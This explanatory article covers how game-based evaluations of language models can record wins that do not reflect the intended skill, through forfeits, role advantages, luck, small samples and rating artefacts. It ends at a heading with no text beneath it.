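# Win conditions in language-model game evaluations: how a model can win without understanding the game

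## What a win in a game is taken to show

Evaluators often test large language models by having them play games such as chess, poker, puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and Werewolf, in which players try to identify the hidden killers among them through discussion. They usually take a win as evidence of an ability such as planning or social judgement, but this inference can be wrong. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had ordinary language models play chess against a program that picked its moves at random. The program won most of the games because the models failed to follow the instructions for submitting a move.

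Every game evaluation has a *win condition*, the rule the software actually uses to determine when a player has won. It also has an *intended skill*, the ability its designers want a win to show. A *false positive* is a win by a player who did not use the intended skill.

### Why evaluators use games

Most comparisons of language models rely on benchmarks, which are usually fixed sets of questions and become less useful over time. Questions and answers leak into the text on which later models train, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing the best models once they all score near 100%. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the launch of the company's Game Arena platform in 2025, proposes games as a remedy because they have a clear result and get harder as the opponents improve. *ZEROSUMEVAL* (Khan, Alyahya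 and colleagues, 2025) adds that each game follows its own sequence of moves out of an enormous number of possible ones, and that an opponent can exploit a player who only repeats memorized moves.

Memory still helps with familiar games. Khan and colleagues themselves attribute the ease with which language models play chess and poker to game records in the models' training text. Some evaluators therefore write new games. For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) built a small strategy game called hexfolk in November 2026, so that no model in the study could have seen its rules or positions before.

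Evaluators often make broad claims based on game results. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, presents chess as a test of strategic reasoning and planning, poker as a test of risk management, and Werewolf as a test of the communication and negotiation that AI assistants will need when they work with people. Whether a win can support such a broad claim depends on how the model came to be recorded as the winner.

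### One game, from position to result

Hexfolk is a convenient example because Lucca describes every stage of how it works. Two players share an island of hexagonal tiles, and each starts with a capital city, one warrior and a little money. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after thirty rounds.

The *referee* is the program that keeps the game state and enforces the rules. At each decision it produces the current position and the list of legal actions. A programming error in the referee can give a player the win, and so can a role with a built-in advantage. Lucca guards against unequal roles by playing every map from both seats. Among the simple reference programs, the first seat won 51.5% of the decided games, close to even. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Game Arena, reports a larger advantage in Dark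 Hex, a connection game in which the opponent's stones stay hidden; the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. In Four in a Row, the first player can always force a win.

Next the *harness*, the software around a model, turns the position into text. It also passes on the model's moves and may give it tools or memory. For hexfolk it supplies the rules, a summary of the position, a terrain map and a list of unharvested resources. Some harnesses do far more, including part of the playing. If the software tests candidate moves or searches ahead, a win is the result of the model and harness together. The text may also accidentally include a cue, such as wording that reveals a hidden role.

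The model then answers, and its move looks the same whether the model worked out the consequences, remembered a similar position or guessed.

The harness must parse the model's reply into a move that the referee accepts. Lucca ran the same small models with two answer formats. In one, the model wrote out its action as a short piece of structured text, and in the other, it picked a number from a list of legal actions. When the models wrote out their actions, 98% of their decisions were unusable, and each time the referee ended the turn. Lucca then set the two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model against each other. The version with the list won 41 games, lost 5 and drew 4, because its opponent hardly moved. Against a player that chose at random, it lost 37 games out of 50. Instead of only ending the turn, some evaluations declare a *forfeit*, a loss for illegal moves, unreadable output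 or a timeout, which gives the other player a win whatever the position on the board.

After each move the referee checks the win condition, which a player may be able to meet without the intended skill. Khan and colleagues use a game called Gandalf, in which one model guards a secret phrase and another tries to get the guard to reveal it. The guard wins if the conversation runs past its turn limit, so a guard facing a weak questioner can win just by reaching that limit. In their experiments, most models guarded the phrase successfully, while only a few had any success extracting it.

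Last, a *scoring program*, the code that turns a finished game or task into a number, records the result. For hexfolk, this is one row in a table, with a log of every decision beside it. A conversation often leaves no final position for a program to check, so some evaluations rely on a *judge*, a person or language model whose opinion decides whether a player succeeded. Judges can show *leniency*, a tendency to accept failures as successes. Scoring programs can also produce unearned wins, through a mistake in the code or a rule that counts something other than play.

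### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty. They can't measure a personality trait directly, as they can height, so they infer it from a test and then have to argue that the test measures that trait. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to AI by treating a capability as a *construct*, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure.

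In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a chain from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. For a chess evaluation, the phenomenon might be planning, the task a series of games, the metric the share of wins, and the claim that the model plans well. If any link fails, the claim is unsupported. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed, only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. They recommend, among other things, measuring only the phenomenon, which in practice means testing side skills such as output formatting separately and checking that automatic parsing works. Hexfolk's two answer formats show why this is needed.

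Two standard checks go back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Measures of the same construct should agree with each other (*convergent validity*) and agree less with measures of other constructs (*discriminant validity*). If chess and checkers both measure planning, a model's chess results should predict its checkers results, and should predict them better than they predict its results in a word game.

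Plomecka and colleagues ranked 39 models on 147,015 matches across ten games. Fifteen AI researchers rated, from 0 to 5, how much each game demands of six abilities, including search and planning, reasoning under uncertainty, and reasoning about other minds. A model's planning score is an average of its winning margins, weighted toward games with high planning ratings. The raters agreed reasonably well, but they were rating what competent play requires, so a model that won its chess games in some other way would get the same credit for planning. Plomecka and colleagues offer the resulting ability profiles only as comparisons within the tested pool of models, and warn against reading them as absolute measures of capability.

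### How much a win weighs

In the strict view of Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, a score supports a claim about a capability only if success requires that capability. Taken game by game, hardly any contest passes, since weak players sometimes win by luck. It is more practical to treat a win as evidence and ask how strong the evidence is. Its weight is a ratio:

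P(win if the player has the skill) ÷ P(win if the player does not have it)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that the player has the skill by this ratio gives the odds after the win. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a skilled player wins 90% of its games and an unskilled player wins 50%. One win then has a modest weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. Weights multiply over separate games, so ten straight wins have a weight of 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357. An evaluator who initially gave the model a one in ten chance of having the skill, or odds of 1 to 9, would end with odds of about 40 to 1 in favour.

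If the same player takes a role that usually wins anyway, as the guard does in Gandalf, and an unskilled player would win 80% of the time, one win weighs 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. Ten straight wins weigh only about 3.2, and the same evaluator would still think the model probably lacks the skill. It would take about fifty straight wins to match the weight of ten in the first case. A loss is stronger evidence than a win, with a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, which is enough to cancel about six wins.

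The multiplication is valid only if the games are independent, and often they are not, because a shortcut that works once may work every time. If an unskilled player has found a flaw in the scoring program that always yields a win, it wins at least as often as a skilled player, so even a thousand wins are no evidence of skill.

Evaluators rarely know how likely a model is to win without the intended skill, because that probability has to cover every other route to a win. One rough estimate is the *chance baseline*, the win rate of a player that picks legal moves at random in the same role. This estimate can be too low, since a player with a good shortcut and no understanding of the game may do much better than chance.

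### Outcome measures and process measures

All of this concerns *outcome measures*, which score only how the game ended. *Process measures* score the moves or the reasoning during the game. Examples are the share of moves that a strong chess engine would also choose and the number of turns on which the model described the position correctly. One game has one outcome but dozens of moves, so process measures provide more evidence per game. They can also show when a player won despite playing badly or lost despite playing well.

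Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe. In positions with at most two legal moves, their best model chose correctly 83.1% of the time, while random choice would score 76.0%. In positions with five or more legal moves, it chose correctly 63.6% of the time, while random choice would score 39.2%. The second score is stronger evidence of skill, even though it is lower, because its likelihood ratio relative to random choice is higher.

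### What it means to understand a game

The question underlying many of these measurements is whether the winner understood the game. Testing this requires a working definition of "understanding". Here, a player understands a game if it knows the rules and the goal, keeps track of the state, and chooses moves because they serve the goal. These criteria are close to the tasks that *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) sets its players, and they leave aside whether a model has any inner experience of playing.

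A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logic language and tested several abilities separately. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the exact next position after a given move in 95.6% of cases, a complete and correct list of legal moves in 83.9%, and the exact position after five moves in 73.4%. In chess, it got the next position right in 85% of cases and the list of legal moves in 15%. Newer models would probably do better on every task, but the gaps show that success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another.

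The same study found a subtler failure. The description of a trading game called *farmers* left out two common-sense rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission when Świechowski and colleagues asked, but when the models had to work out the next position, they followed the game they expected and applied the missing rules anyway.

A player can also know nearly all of a game's rules but lack one that often decides who wins. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had language models write a game's rules as a computer program, which a conventional search algorithm then used to choose moves. One program lacked a tiebreak rule that awards the game on material when play reaches the move limit, so the search chose moves for a slightly wrong objective. The program agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the positions that the search visited. Even so, the player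 using it scored 0.404 points per game against an opponent with the full rules, counting a draw as half a point. When both players had the full rules, the score was about 0.495. The missing rule takes effect in about 2.5% of games played at random, but it decides roughly half the games between competent players.

Hexfolk is the opposite case, where models follow the rules but miss the purpose of the game. The models that picked from a list never made an illegal move, but most did worse than random choice. Short turns may be part of the reason. In Lucca's logs, the 8-billion-parameter model took about one action per turn before ending it, while the random player took nearly three, so the model left units idle and money unspent. Short turns cannot be the whole explanation, because another small model was about as active as the random player and still failed to beat it.

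It is harder to detect when a model plays good moves without having the concepts behind them. Nagar and Tan found that the internal representations of their trained tic-tac-toe models mostly encoded facts already visible in the prompt, such as how full the board was. They found only weak traces of forks, which are moves that create two threats at once, and of the board's symmetries. When they rotated or reflected a position, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. This suggests pattern-matching but doesn't prove it, because many positions have several equally good moves, and a player who understood the game might also choose a different one after the board turns.

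## Winning by luck: chance baselines, sample sizes and ratings

A player that understands nothing about a game still wins some of the time. That win rate depends on the game, the role and the opponents, and an evaluator who does not know it cannot tell whether a record of wins is impressive.

### The chance baseline

In a small game, an evaluator can calculate the chance baseline exactly. In tic-tac-toe between two players who each pick an empty square at random, nobody can win before the fifth move, when the first player places a third mark. There are 84 ways to choose three squares out of nine, and 8 of them form a line, so the first player wins on move five in 8/84 of games, or 9.5%. After move six, the second player has the same 8 in 84 chance of holding a line, but in some of those games the first player has already won with a parallel line on move five. The second player therefore wins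 on move six in 8.8% of all games. The same kind of count gives the chance of a win on each remaining move.

| Move | Who can win on this move | Share of all games |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | First player | 9.5% |
| 6 | Second player | 8.8% |
| 7 | First player | 26.4% |
| 8 | Second player | 20.0% |
| 9 | First player | 22.5% |
| – | Nobody (draw) | 12.7% |

The first player wins about 58% of games and the second about 29%, although they play the same way. An evaluator who always gave one of them the first move would record it as winning twice as often as the other. If they took turns going first, each would win about 44%.

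Larger games have too many possible sequences of moves to count, so evaluators estimate the baseline by having a random player play a few thousand games in the model's role. The random player has to face the same opponents as the model. A random tic-tac-toe player moving first wins 58% of its games against another random player and none against a perfect one. When several equally matched players compete and only one can win, each has a baseline of one divided by the number of players.

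In most games, a player's role affects its chance of winning, though rarely as much as in tic-tac-toe. White has a small advantage in chess. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) proved that the dealer has a significant advantage in a simple two-player form of poker. The difference between roles can be larger in social games. In *Carrot Parsnip*, the model Llama 4 Maverick won 76% of its games in one role and 32% in the other.

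The usual remedy is to have every model play every role equally often. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the technical report on a platform that Google DeepMind runs with the data-science site Kaggle. In its chess test, each pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour. If a game also involves random events, evaluators can replay the same events with the seats swapped. The site Clocktower Radio tests models on Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which a good team tries to find and execute a hidden Demon. According to its *How It Works* page, every match consists of two games with the same roles and the teams swapped. The two games still drew different random numbers until April 2026, when the site began using the same random seed for both (*Changelog*, 2026).

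### How many games are enough

Even with the right baseline, a short series of games can mislead. If a player's true win rate is p and it plays n independent games, then about 95% of the time its observed win rate will lie within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 30 games at a 50% win rate, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 30) = 0.179, or about 18 percentage points either way. A model that wins 19 of 30 games may therefore be no better than its opponent. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games, and a margin of 5 points takes about 384.

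The 40 chess games per pair in Game Arena leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for a single pairing. For the platform's first chess leaderboard in 2025, Google promised more than a hundred games per pair, which reduces the margin to just under 10 points. Google was right to keep that leaderboard separate from the knockout tournament it staged for the public. A player that beats every opponent 70% of the time wins three knockout rounds in a row only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time, so another player usually wins an eight-player bracket.

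### Thirty games of battle royale

*A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) reports a test in which eleven models played 30 games of battle royale, a shooting game that ends when one player is left alive. Liang works for OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 games, or 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 5. GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.6 won none.

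If all eleven models were equally good, each would win one game in eleven (9%) on average, or about 2.7 of the 30 games. The probability that a given model wins 13 or more is below one in a million. The probability that at least one of the eleven does so is about eleven times higher, roughly 1 in 100,000. The games were not fully independent, because the models kept notes between games and could reuse tactics that had worked. This makes a long run of wins more likely than the calculation suggests, but the dependence would have to be very strong to make 13 wins plausible by luck. Grok was almost certainly better than the average player at winning this game, but how much better is less clear, because 13 wins out of 30 are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 27% to 61%.

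Luck could easily explain the winless models. A model with a 1 in 11 chance of winning each game has a (10/11)^30, or about 6%, chance of winning none of 30 games. With eleven such models, at least one goes winless about half the time. If all eleven were equal, three would go winless only about 1% of the time, but Grok won too many games for them to be equal. If the other ten were equal to each other and shared the 17 games that Grok did not win, three or more of them would go winless about 18% of the time.

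Second place doesn't mean much either. A model of average strength wins five or more games out of 30 about 13% of the time, so among eleven such models, one or two would usually win that many. Liang also compares models by cost per win, $0.97 for Grok and $26.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with only five wins, one or two games ending differently would have changed that figure a good deal.

### Poker, where the cards outweigh the play

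Most language-model poker tests use two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player can bet all of their chips at any time. Evaluators measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, and usually report winnings per 100 hands. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.05 per hand, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), but a single hand can swing by hundreds of big blinds (*PokerSkill*, 2026).

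Suppose the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds, meaning that it typically lands about that far from the average. That is 300 times the professional's edge. Averaging over n hands divides the standard deviation by √n, so the 95% margin of error shrinks to the size of the edge only after (1.96 × 300)² hands, or about 346,000.

Many published tests are far shorter. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 sessions that each began with 1,000 chips. GPT won 565 chips in the first session and lost its whole stack in the second. After 50 sessions, only Claude and Kimi had totals that differed from zero by more than the margin of error. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credited consistent play for the victory of OpenAI's o3 in a five-day event. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that each model played about 3,800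 hands in that event, which is too few to tell consistent play from good cards.

Provost and colleagues had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program far stronger than any professional. GPT-5.4 finished ahead by 29 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21, but after a correction for luck, both had lost by a wide margin.

With the correction, called AIVAT, the evaluator estimates a player's expected winnings just before and just after each card is dealt, and subtracts the difference, which is due to luck, from the result of the hand. The evaluator can do the same for the program's own choices, because the program often picks between actions at random with known probabilities. The evaluator also replaces the hand the program held with an average over all the hands it could have held at that point. These adjustments average zero over many hands, so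 they remove noise without favouring either side.

| Big blinds per 100 hands | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips actually won | +29.1 | +20.9 |
| Averaged over the program's possible hands | +5.5 | +5.6 |
| Luck in the cards, to subtract | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Luck in the program's choices, to subtract | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| Luck-adjusted result | −17.8 | −20.4 |

Provost and colleagues estimate that AIVAT gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands. *PokerSkill* puts the reduction on the same platform at a factor of thirty, so 5,000 corrected hands give about the same precision as 150,000 raw ones. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, that many raw hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) adds a safe way to stop early. If an evaluator checks the score after every batch and stops as soon as it looks decisive, the result is more likely to be due to luck. *AV-AIVAT*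 uses a wider margin of error that stays valid however often the evaluator checks, and its title puts the total saving at a factor of 74.

The poker results also show that random play can be too easy a baseline. Against GTO Wizard AI, a program that acted at random lost 285 big blinds per 100 hands, and one that folded whenever it could not check lost only 65. The older model GPT-4 lost 136, so it did better than random play but worse than the simple folding program.

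AIVAT depends on knowing one player's strategy, which evaluators do not have when two language models play each other. Kaggle instead used an older method, duplicate deals. The software shuffles the decks in advance, and the two models play each sequence of 100 hands twice, exchanging seats and cards the second time. If one model receives a pair of aces in the first run, the other receives it in the second, so the advantage largely cancels. Some luck remains because the models bet differently, and the same cards then lead to different situations. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they compensated by having the models play many hands. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, or 20,000 hands. Ten models make 45 pairs, so they played 900,000 hands in total, 180,000 for each model.

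That was enough to separate the winner, GPT-5.2, at 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, from o3 at 29.7, but not to rank DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, which lost between 10 and 19. To estimate these margins, Kaggle resampled whole 100-hand sequences instead of single hands. The models could see earlier hands in a sequence and adapt to them, so single hands were not independent.

The ranking also depended on what counted as winning. Kaggle ranked models by chips, which put Grok 4 third. But Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, and much of its total came from large wins, above all against GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches.

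### How an Elo rating works

Once many models have played each other, evaluators usually summarize the results as Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of points for A, counting a draw as half a point, is

E_A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

In the Elo system, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A player who leads by 100 points has an expected score of 64%, and one who leads by 400 has 91%, or odds of ten to one. In the original version of the system, each game changes a player's rating by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a fixed number such as 20. With K = 20, a favourite expected to score 92% gains 1.6 points for a win and loses 18.4 for a defeat.

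This updating suits people, whose strength changes over time. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so the order of its games shouldn't affect its rating. Plomecka and colleagues therefore use the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ and sets the probability that A beats B at γ_A ÷ (γ_A + γ_B). The software searches for the strengths that best fit all the results at once and converts them to the Elo scale as 400 × log₁₀ γ. Clocktower Radio also switched to Bradley–Terry in April 2026 and found the new ratings similar but more stable.

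In another Clocktower test, Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another the whole evil team, so a weak model couldn't win because of strong teammates. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Putting 430 into the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−1.075)) = 0.92, and Patel concludes that Astra wins about 92% of its games against the older model.

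That 92% is predicted from the ratings and may differ from Astra's actual win rate against Opus 4.6. If ten models had shared the 386 games evenly, each pair would have played fewer than nine. The ratings compensate by using results against shared opponents. If Astra usually beats a third model that usually beats Opus 4.6, its predicted win rate against Opus 4.6 is higher still. At win rates this high, a small change also corresponds to a large difference in rating. A win rate of 96% instead of 92% would mean a gap of about 550 points, so a handful of upsets can shift the gap by a hundred points or more. Luck is a poor explanation for a lead this large, but its exact size has a wide margin of error.

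### How ratings mislead

Telling apart two models with close ratings takes far more games than most evaluations provide. In Game Arena's chess test, Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash 1297. With a 28-point gap, Pro would be expected to score 54% against Flash. Confirming head to head that Pro scores above 50% would take about 600 games, but the two played 40. Results against other models help, but only if we assume that the model that does better against them will also do better against its closest rival.

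Plomecka and colleagues schedule more games for pairs of players whose relative strength is uncertain. Their software uses the fitted model to calculate the probability that one player in a pair is stronger than the other. The pair plays its full quota of games until that probability exceeds 95%. The quota then shrinks toward zero, but it can grow again if later results lower the probability. In Game Arena, this method required about 62% fewer games than a fixed schedule would have.

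Playing more games doesn't make ratings accurate when the results don't fit on a single scale. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. With equal numbers of games, all three get the same rating, so the formula predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is off by 20 percentage points however many games they play. Milder versions of this occur in real results. GPT-5 mini finished last in Kaggle's poker test, losing 95 big blinds per 100 hands, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished two places above it.

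Now add seven copies of B, so that the pool contains A, C and eight identical Bs. A and C then play most of their games against B, which usually loses to A and beats C. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 200 points above C and predicts that A will win 76% of their games, but A still wins 30%, because no model's play has changed. This could easily happen in an evaluation that enters several versions of one company's model, since those versions are likely to share strengths and weaknesses.

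Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied the same weakness in leaderboards where users submit prompts and models compete to give the better answer. They simulated developers who keep releasing whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. Over successive releases, the models specialized in the skills that were common among the prompts, at the expense of other skills. The specialization became stronger when the simulated users also added the prompts that best separated the models. In a game, a developer could similarly get a high rating by training a model to beat the most common type of opponent, even if the model doesn't play well in general.

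A rating also depends on which other models are in the pool. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so evaluators choose the zero point. Game Arena's chess test sets its weakest model to 0, so if a model 200 points weaker joined, Gemini 3 Pro would rise from 1325 to 1525 without playing a game. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a report on a Werewolf test, notes that the model in last place is not necessarily bad, because the organizers picked only models that already played reasonably well. Plomecka and colleagues keep the scale steady when new models join by fixing the average rating of a group of unchanged models. An Elo rating also counts a forfeit like any other win unless the rating model separates the two.

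### Fixed opponents

Measuring every model against the same opponents also stops the scale from drifting. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses ladders of conventional game programs for eight games, from tic-tac-toe to mahjong. Level 0 plays random legal moves, so the ladder includes a chance baseline. Each higher level usually beats the one below in 70% to 90% of games. A model moves up a level if it wins at least half of its decided games. Where possible, a level has two or four programs that work in different ways, so that a model cannot advance by exploiting patterns in one program's play. A new model needs to play only the programs on the ladder, not every other model, and its result stays comparable as other models are added or removed.

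The models played each seat equally often, and all of them used the same 32 random seeds. Li and colleagues write that this eliminates luck as a confounding variable, but their hold'em results suggest that luck still mattered. Against the random player, DeepSeek V3.2 won 8 hold'em matches and lost 8, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 9 and lost 7. At gomoku, a five-in-a-row game without hidden information or chance, both beat the random player all 16 times. A random poker player often bets large amounts for no reason, so one big pot can probably decide a hold'em match, which lasted only 20 hands.

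Gemini 3 Pro reached the top of the hold'em ladder with records of 32–28, 32–32 and 32–30 at the three levels above random play. GPT-5.2 did not get past the first of those levels, with a record of 30–32. With about 64 matches per level, the margin of error is 12 percentage points either way, so these records hardly differ. In Kaggle's much longer test, GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini 3 Pro eighth of ten. The opponents were different, and a model can do well against simple programs and badly against other language models. Even so, Kaggle's 180,000 hands per model are much better evidence about poker than a few hundred short matches.

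The chess ladder had the opposite fault. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each won all 16 games against the random player and lost all 32 at the next level. The gap between the two levels was so large that the results showed only that all three models' playing strength was somewhere in between.

A fixed opponent also reveals only the mistakes it exploits. Provost and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent that chooses uniformly at random, every strategy breaks even on average, including always playing rock, which an attentive opponent would quickly beat. Their poker program does not adapt to its opponents either, so a model could do reasonably well against it and still be easy to exploit.

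### Kaggle's equilibrium rating for Werewolf

Werewolf combines several of these difficulties. Game Arena's version has eight players: two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. The two sides do not win equally often by default, so a model's raw win rate depends partly on which roles it receives. It also depends on its teammates. Kelly's February 2026 announcement of the leaderboard showed an "Equilibrium Rating" instead of Elo. This rating is based on the method that Liu and colleagues developed to address redundant entries.

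They treat the evaluation as a game. In the version with prompts, two players each choose a model, a third chooses a prompt, and each player's score depends on how the two models compare on that prompt. An equilibrium is a set of choices, usually randomized, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A model's rating is what a player would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium, so a rating of zero means the player would neither gain nor lose. The ratings therefore measure models against the equilibrium mix of opponents instead of the average opponent.

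In the example with eight copies of B, the equilibrium mix gives a third of the weight to A, a third to C, and a third to all the Bs together. A, C and every B score 50% against this mix, so the copies no longer affect the ratings. Ordinary equilibrium calculations do not guarantee this, because a game can have many equilibria and the usual rule for choosing among them is sensitive to copies. Liu and colleagues designed a measure that counts entries that behave alike as one. A new model that plays differently can still change every model's rating.

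For Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used this framework to divide each model's rating into contributions from the four roles, based on 31,472 games. If ten models shared the seats evenly, each filled about 25,000 of them and played the Seer, the rarest kind of role, about 3,100 times, which brings the margin for a single role below 2 points. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash made positive contributions on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast made negative contributions as the Seer, who privately learns other players' roles and has to share the information without drawing suspicion. A single win rate would have hidden these differences between roles. Dividing credit among teammates is harder, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list it as an open problem, because a villager who votes badly still wins if the other villagers find the werewolves.

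## Winning because the opponent broke the rules or stopped playing

A model can have a winning streak far too long to be luck if its opponents keep forfeiting by making illegal moves or giving unreadable replies.

### How a forfeit happens

If the harness finds no move in the model's reply, or the referee rejects the move, the model usually gets another try. If the model runs out of tries, the referee ends the game and records a win for the opponent, even if the opponent was one move from losing.

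Evaluators differ in how many illegal moves they tolerate. In Game Arena's chess test, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues allow four attempts per move and tell the model only that its move was invalid, not why. The public benchmark chessbenchllm allows one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. This limit seems to apply to the whole game rather than to each move, because every forfeited game in the logs has exactly two illegal moves, regardless of its length.

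How an evaluation penalizes illegal moves greatly affects the result. Suppose 90% of a model's attempts are legal and its errors are independent. If the second illegal move loses the game, the model can complete 40 legal moves only if it makes at most one error along the way. The probability of that is 0.9⁴⁰ × (1 + 40 × 0.1), or about 7%.

| A player forfeits on | Chance of completing 40 moves, 90% legal | Chance of completing 40 moves, 98% legal |
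|---|---|---|
| The second illegal move of the game | 7% | 80% |
| The second illegal attempt at one move | 67% | 98% |
| The fourth illegal attempt at one move | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

In practice, retries help less than this, because a model that has lost track of the board tends to repeat the same kind of mistake.

An evaluation can also penalize a failure without ending the game. In Game Arena's poker test, a model that submits two illegal actions in a row must check if it can and otherwise fold, so it loses at most what it has already bet on that hand. In Werewolf, a model whose replies remain unreadable loses only its turn.

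### LLM Chess

Kolasani and colleagues had each of 44 models play 30 games as Black against a random player, an opponent so weak that a model's main task was to finish the game. At each move, the model could ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it failed to move within ten conversation turns, or to give a valid reply within three attempts in any one turn. A game that reached 100 moves per side was a draw.

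Fifteen of the models were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in a separate stage before they answer.

| How the game ended | 29 non-reasoning models | 15 reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| The model broke down and lost | 71.9% | 24.4% |
| The random player checkmated the model | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Draw | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| The model checkmated the random player | 0.7% | 45.4% |

The random player won 74.7% of its games against the non-reasoning models, and about 96% of those wins came because the model broke the rules or stopped playing. All of its wins against the reasoning models came the same way. Between two random players, White wins only about 10.5% of games, since random moves seldom lead to checkmate. The random player therefore won about seven times as often against non-reasoning models as against a copy of itself, without playing any better. These averages also leave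 out more than ten models that scored zero, often because they could not follow the instructions.

The scores of two non-reasoning models differed mainly because one avoided breakdowns and the other didn't. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite each checkmated the random player once and lost to checkmate twice. GPT-4o kept making legal moves until the game was drawn in its other 27 games, while Gemini broke down in all 27 of its own. Draws count as half a point, so GPT-4o scored 48.3% and ranked second among the 29 non-reasoning models, while Gemini scored 3.3% and ranked 28th.

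The random player soon became too easy for stronger models to beat. None of the 13 models in the project's first test won a game, Saplin reports in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*. The first meaningful wins came from OpenAI's o1 models, and by September 2025 Saplin judged that GPT-5 could beat an average player on chess.com. The project then added a conventional chess engine with adjustable strength as a second opponent.

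Illegal moves have become rarer, but they still occur. In November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* reported that 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves at high reasoning effort were legal on the first attempt, compared with 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. If errors were independent and a second illegal move forfeited the game, Astra would forfeit about 2% of 40-move games and Fable about 17%. Fable's figure comes from only 11 games, so its true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

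### Checkmate only, or any win

Kolasani and colleagues count a win for the model only if it checkmates its opponent. The project's earlier leaderboard also counted a win when the opponent failed to make a move, and the software documentation they provided in January 2026 still lists opponents' errors and timeouts among the ways to win.

The choice between the broad and narrow win conditions does not affect a model's wins against a random player or a chess engine, because these programs never submit an illegal move. It matters when the opponent is a language model. For example, the random player won 74.7% of its games against the non-reasoning models under the broad condition and would have won 2.8% under the narrow one.

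The two kinds of win also differ in their weight as evidence. A strong player would win nearly every game against those models, so a win under the broad condition has a weight of about 1 ÷ 0.747 = 1.3, which makes it almost no evidence. Under the narrow condition, a strong player would get no credit when its opponent broke the rules or stopped playing early, but it would probably give checkmate in at least the 28% of games that the models played to the end. A checkmate would then have a weight of at least 0.28 ÷ 0.028 = 10.

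A model can even checkmate its opponent by accident. In January 2025, Saplin ran more games and found that a few non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, occasionally beat the random player. They typically had fewer or less valuable pieces left than their opponent, and he doubted that they were really playing chess.

### The Kaggle exhibition and a public game log

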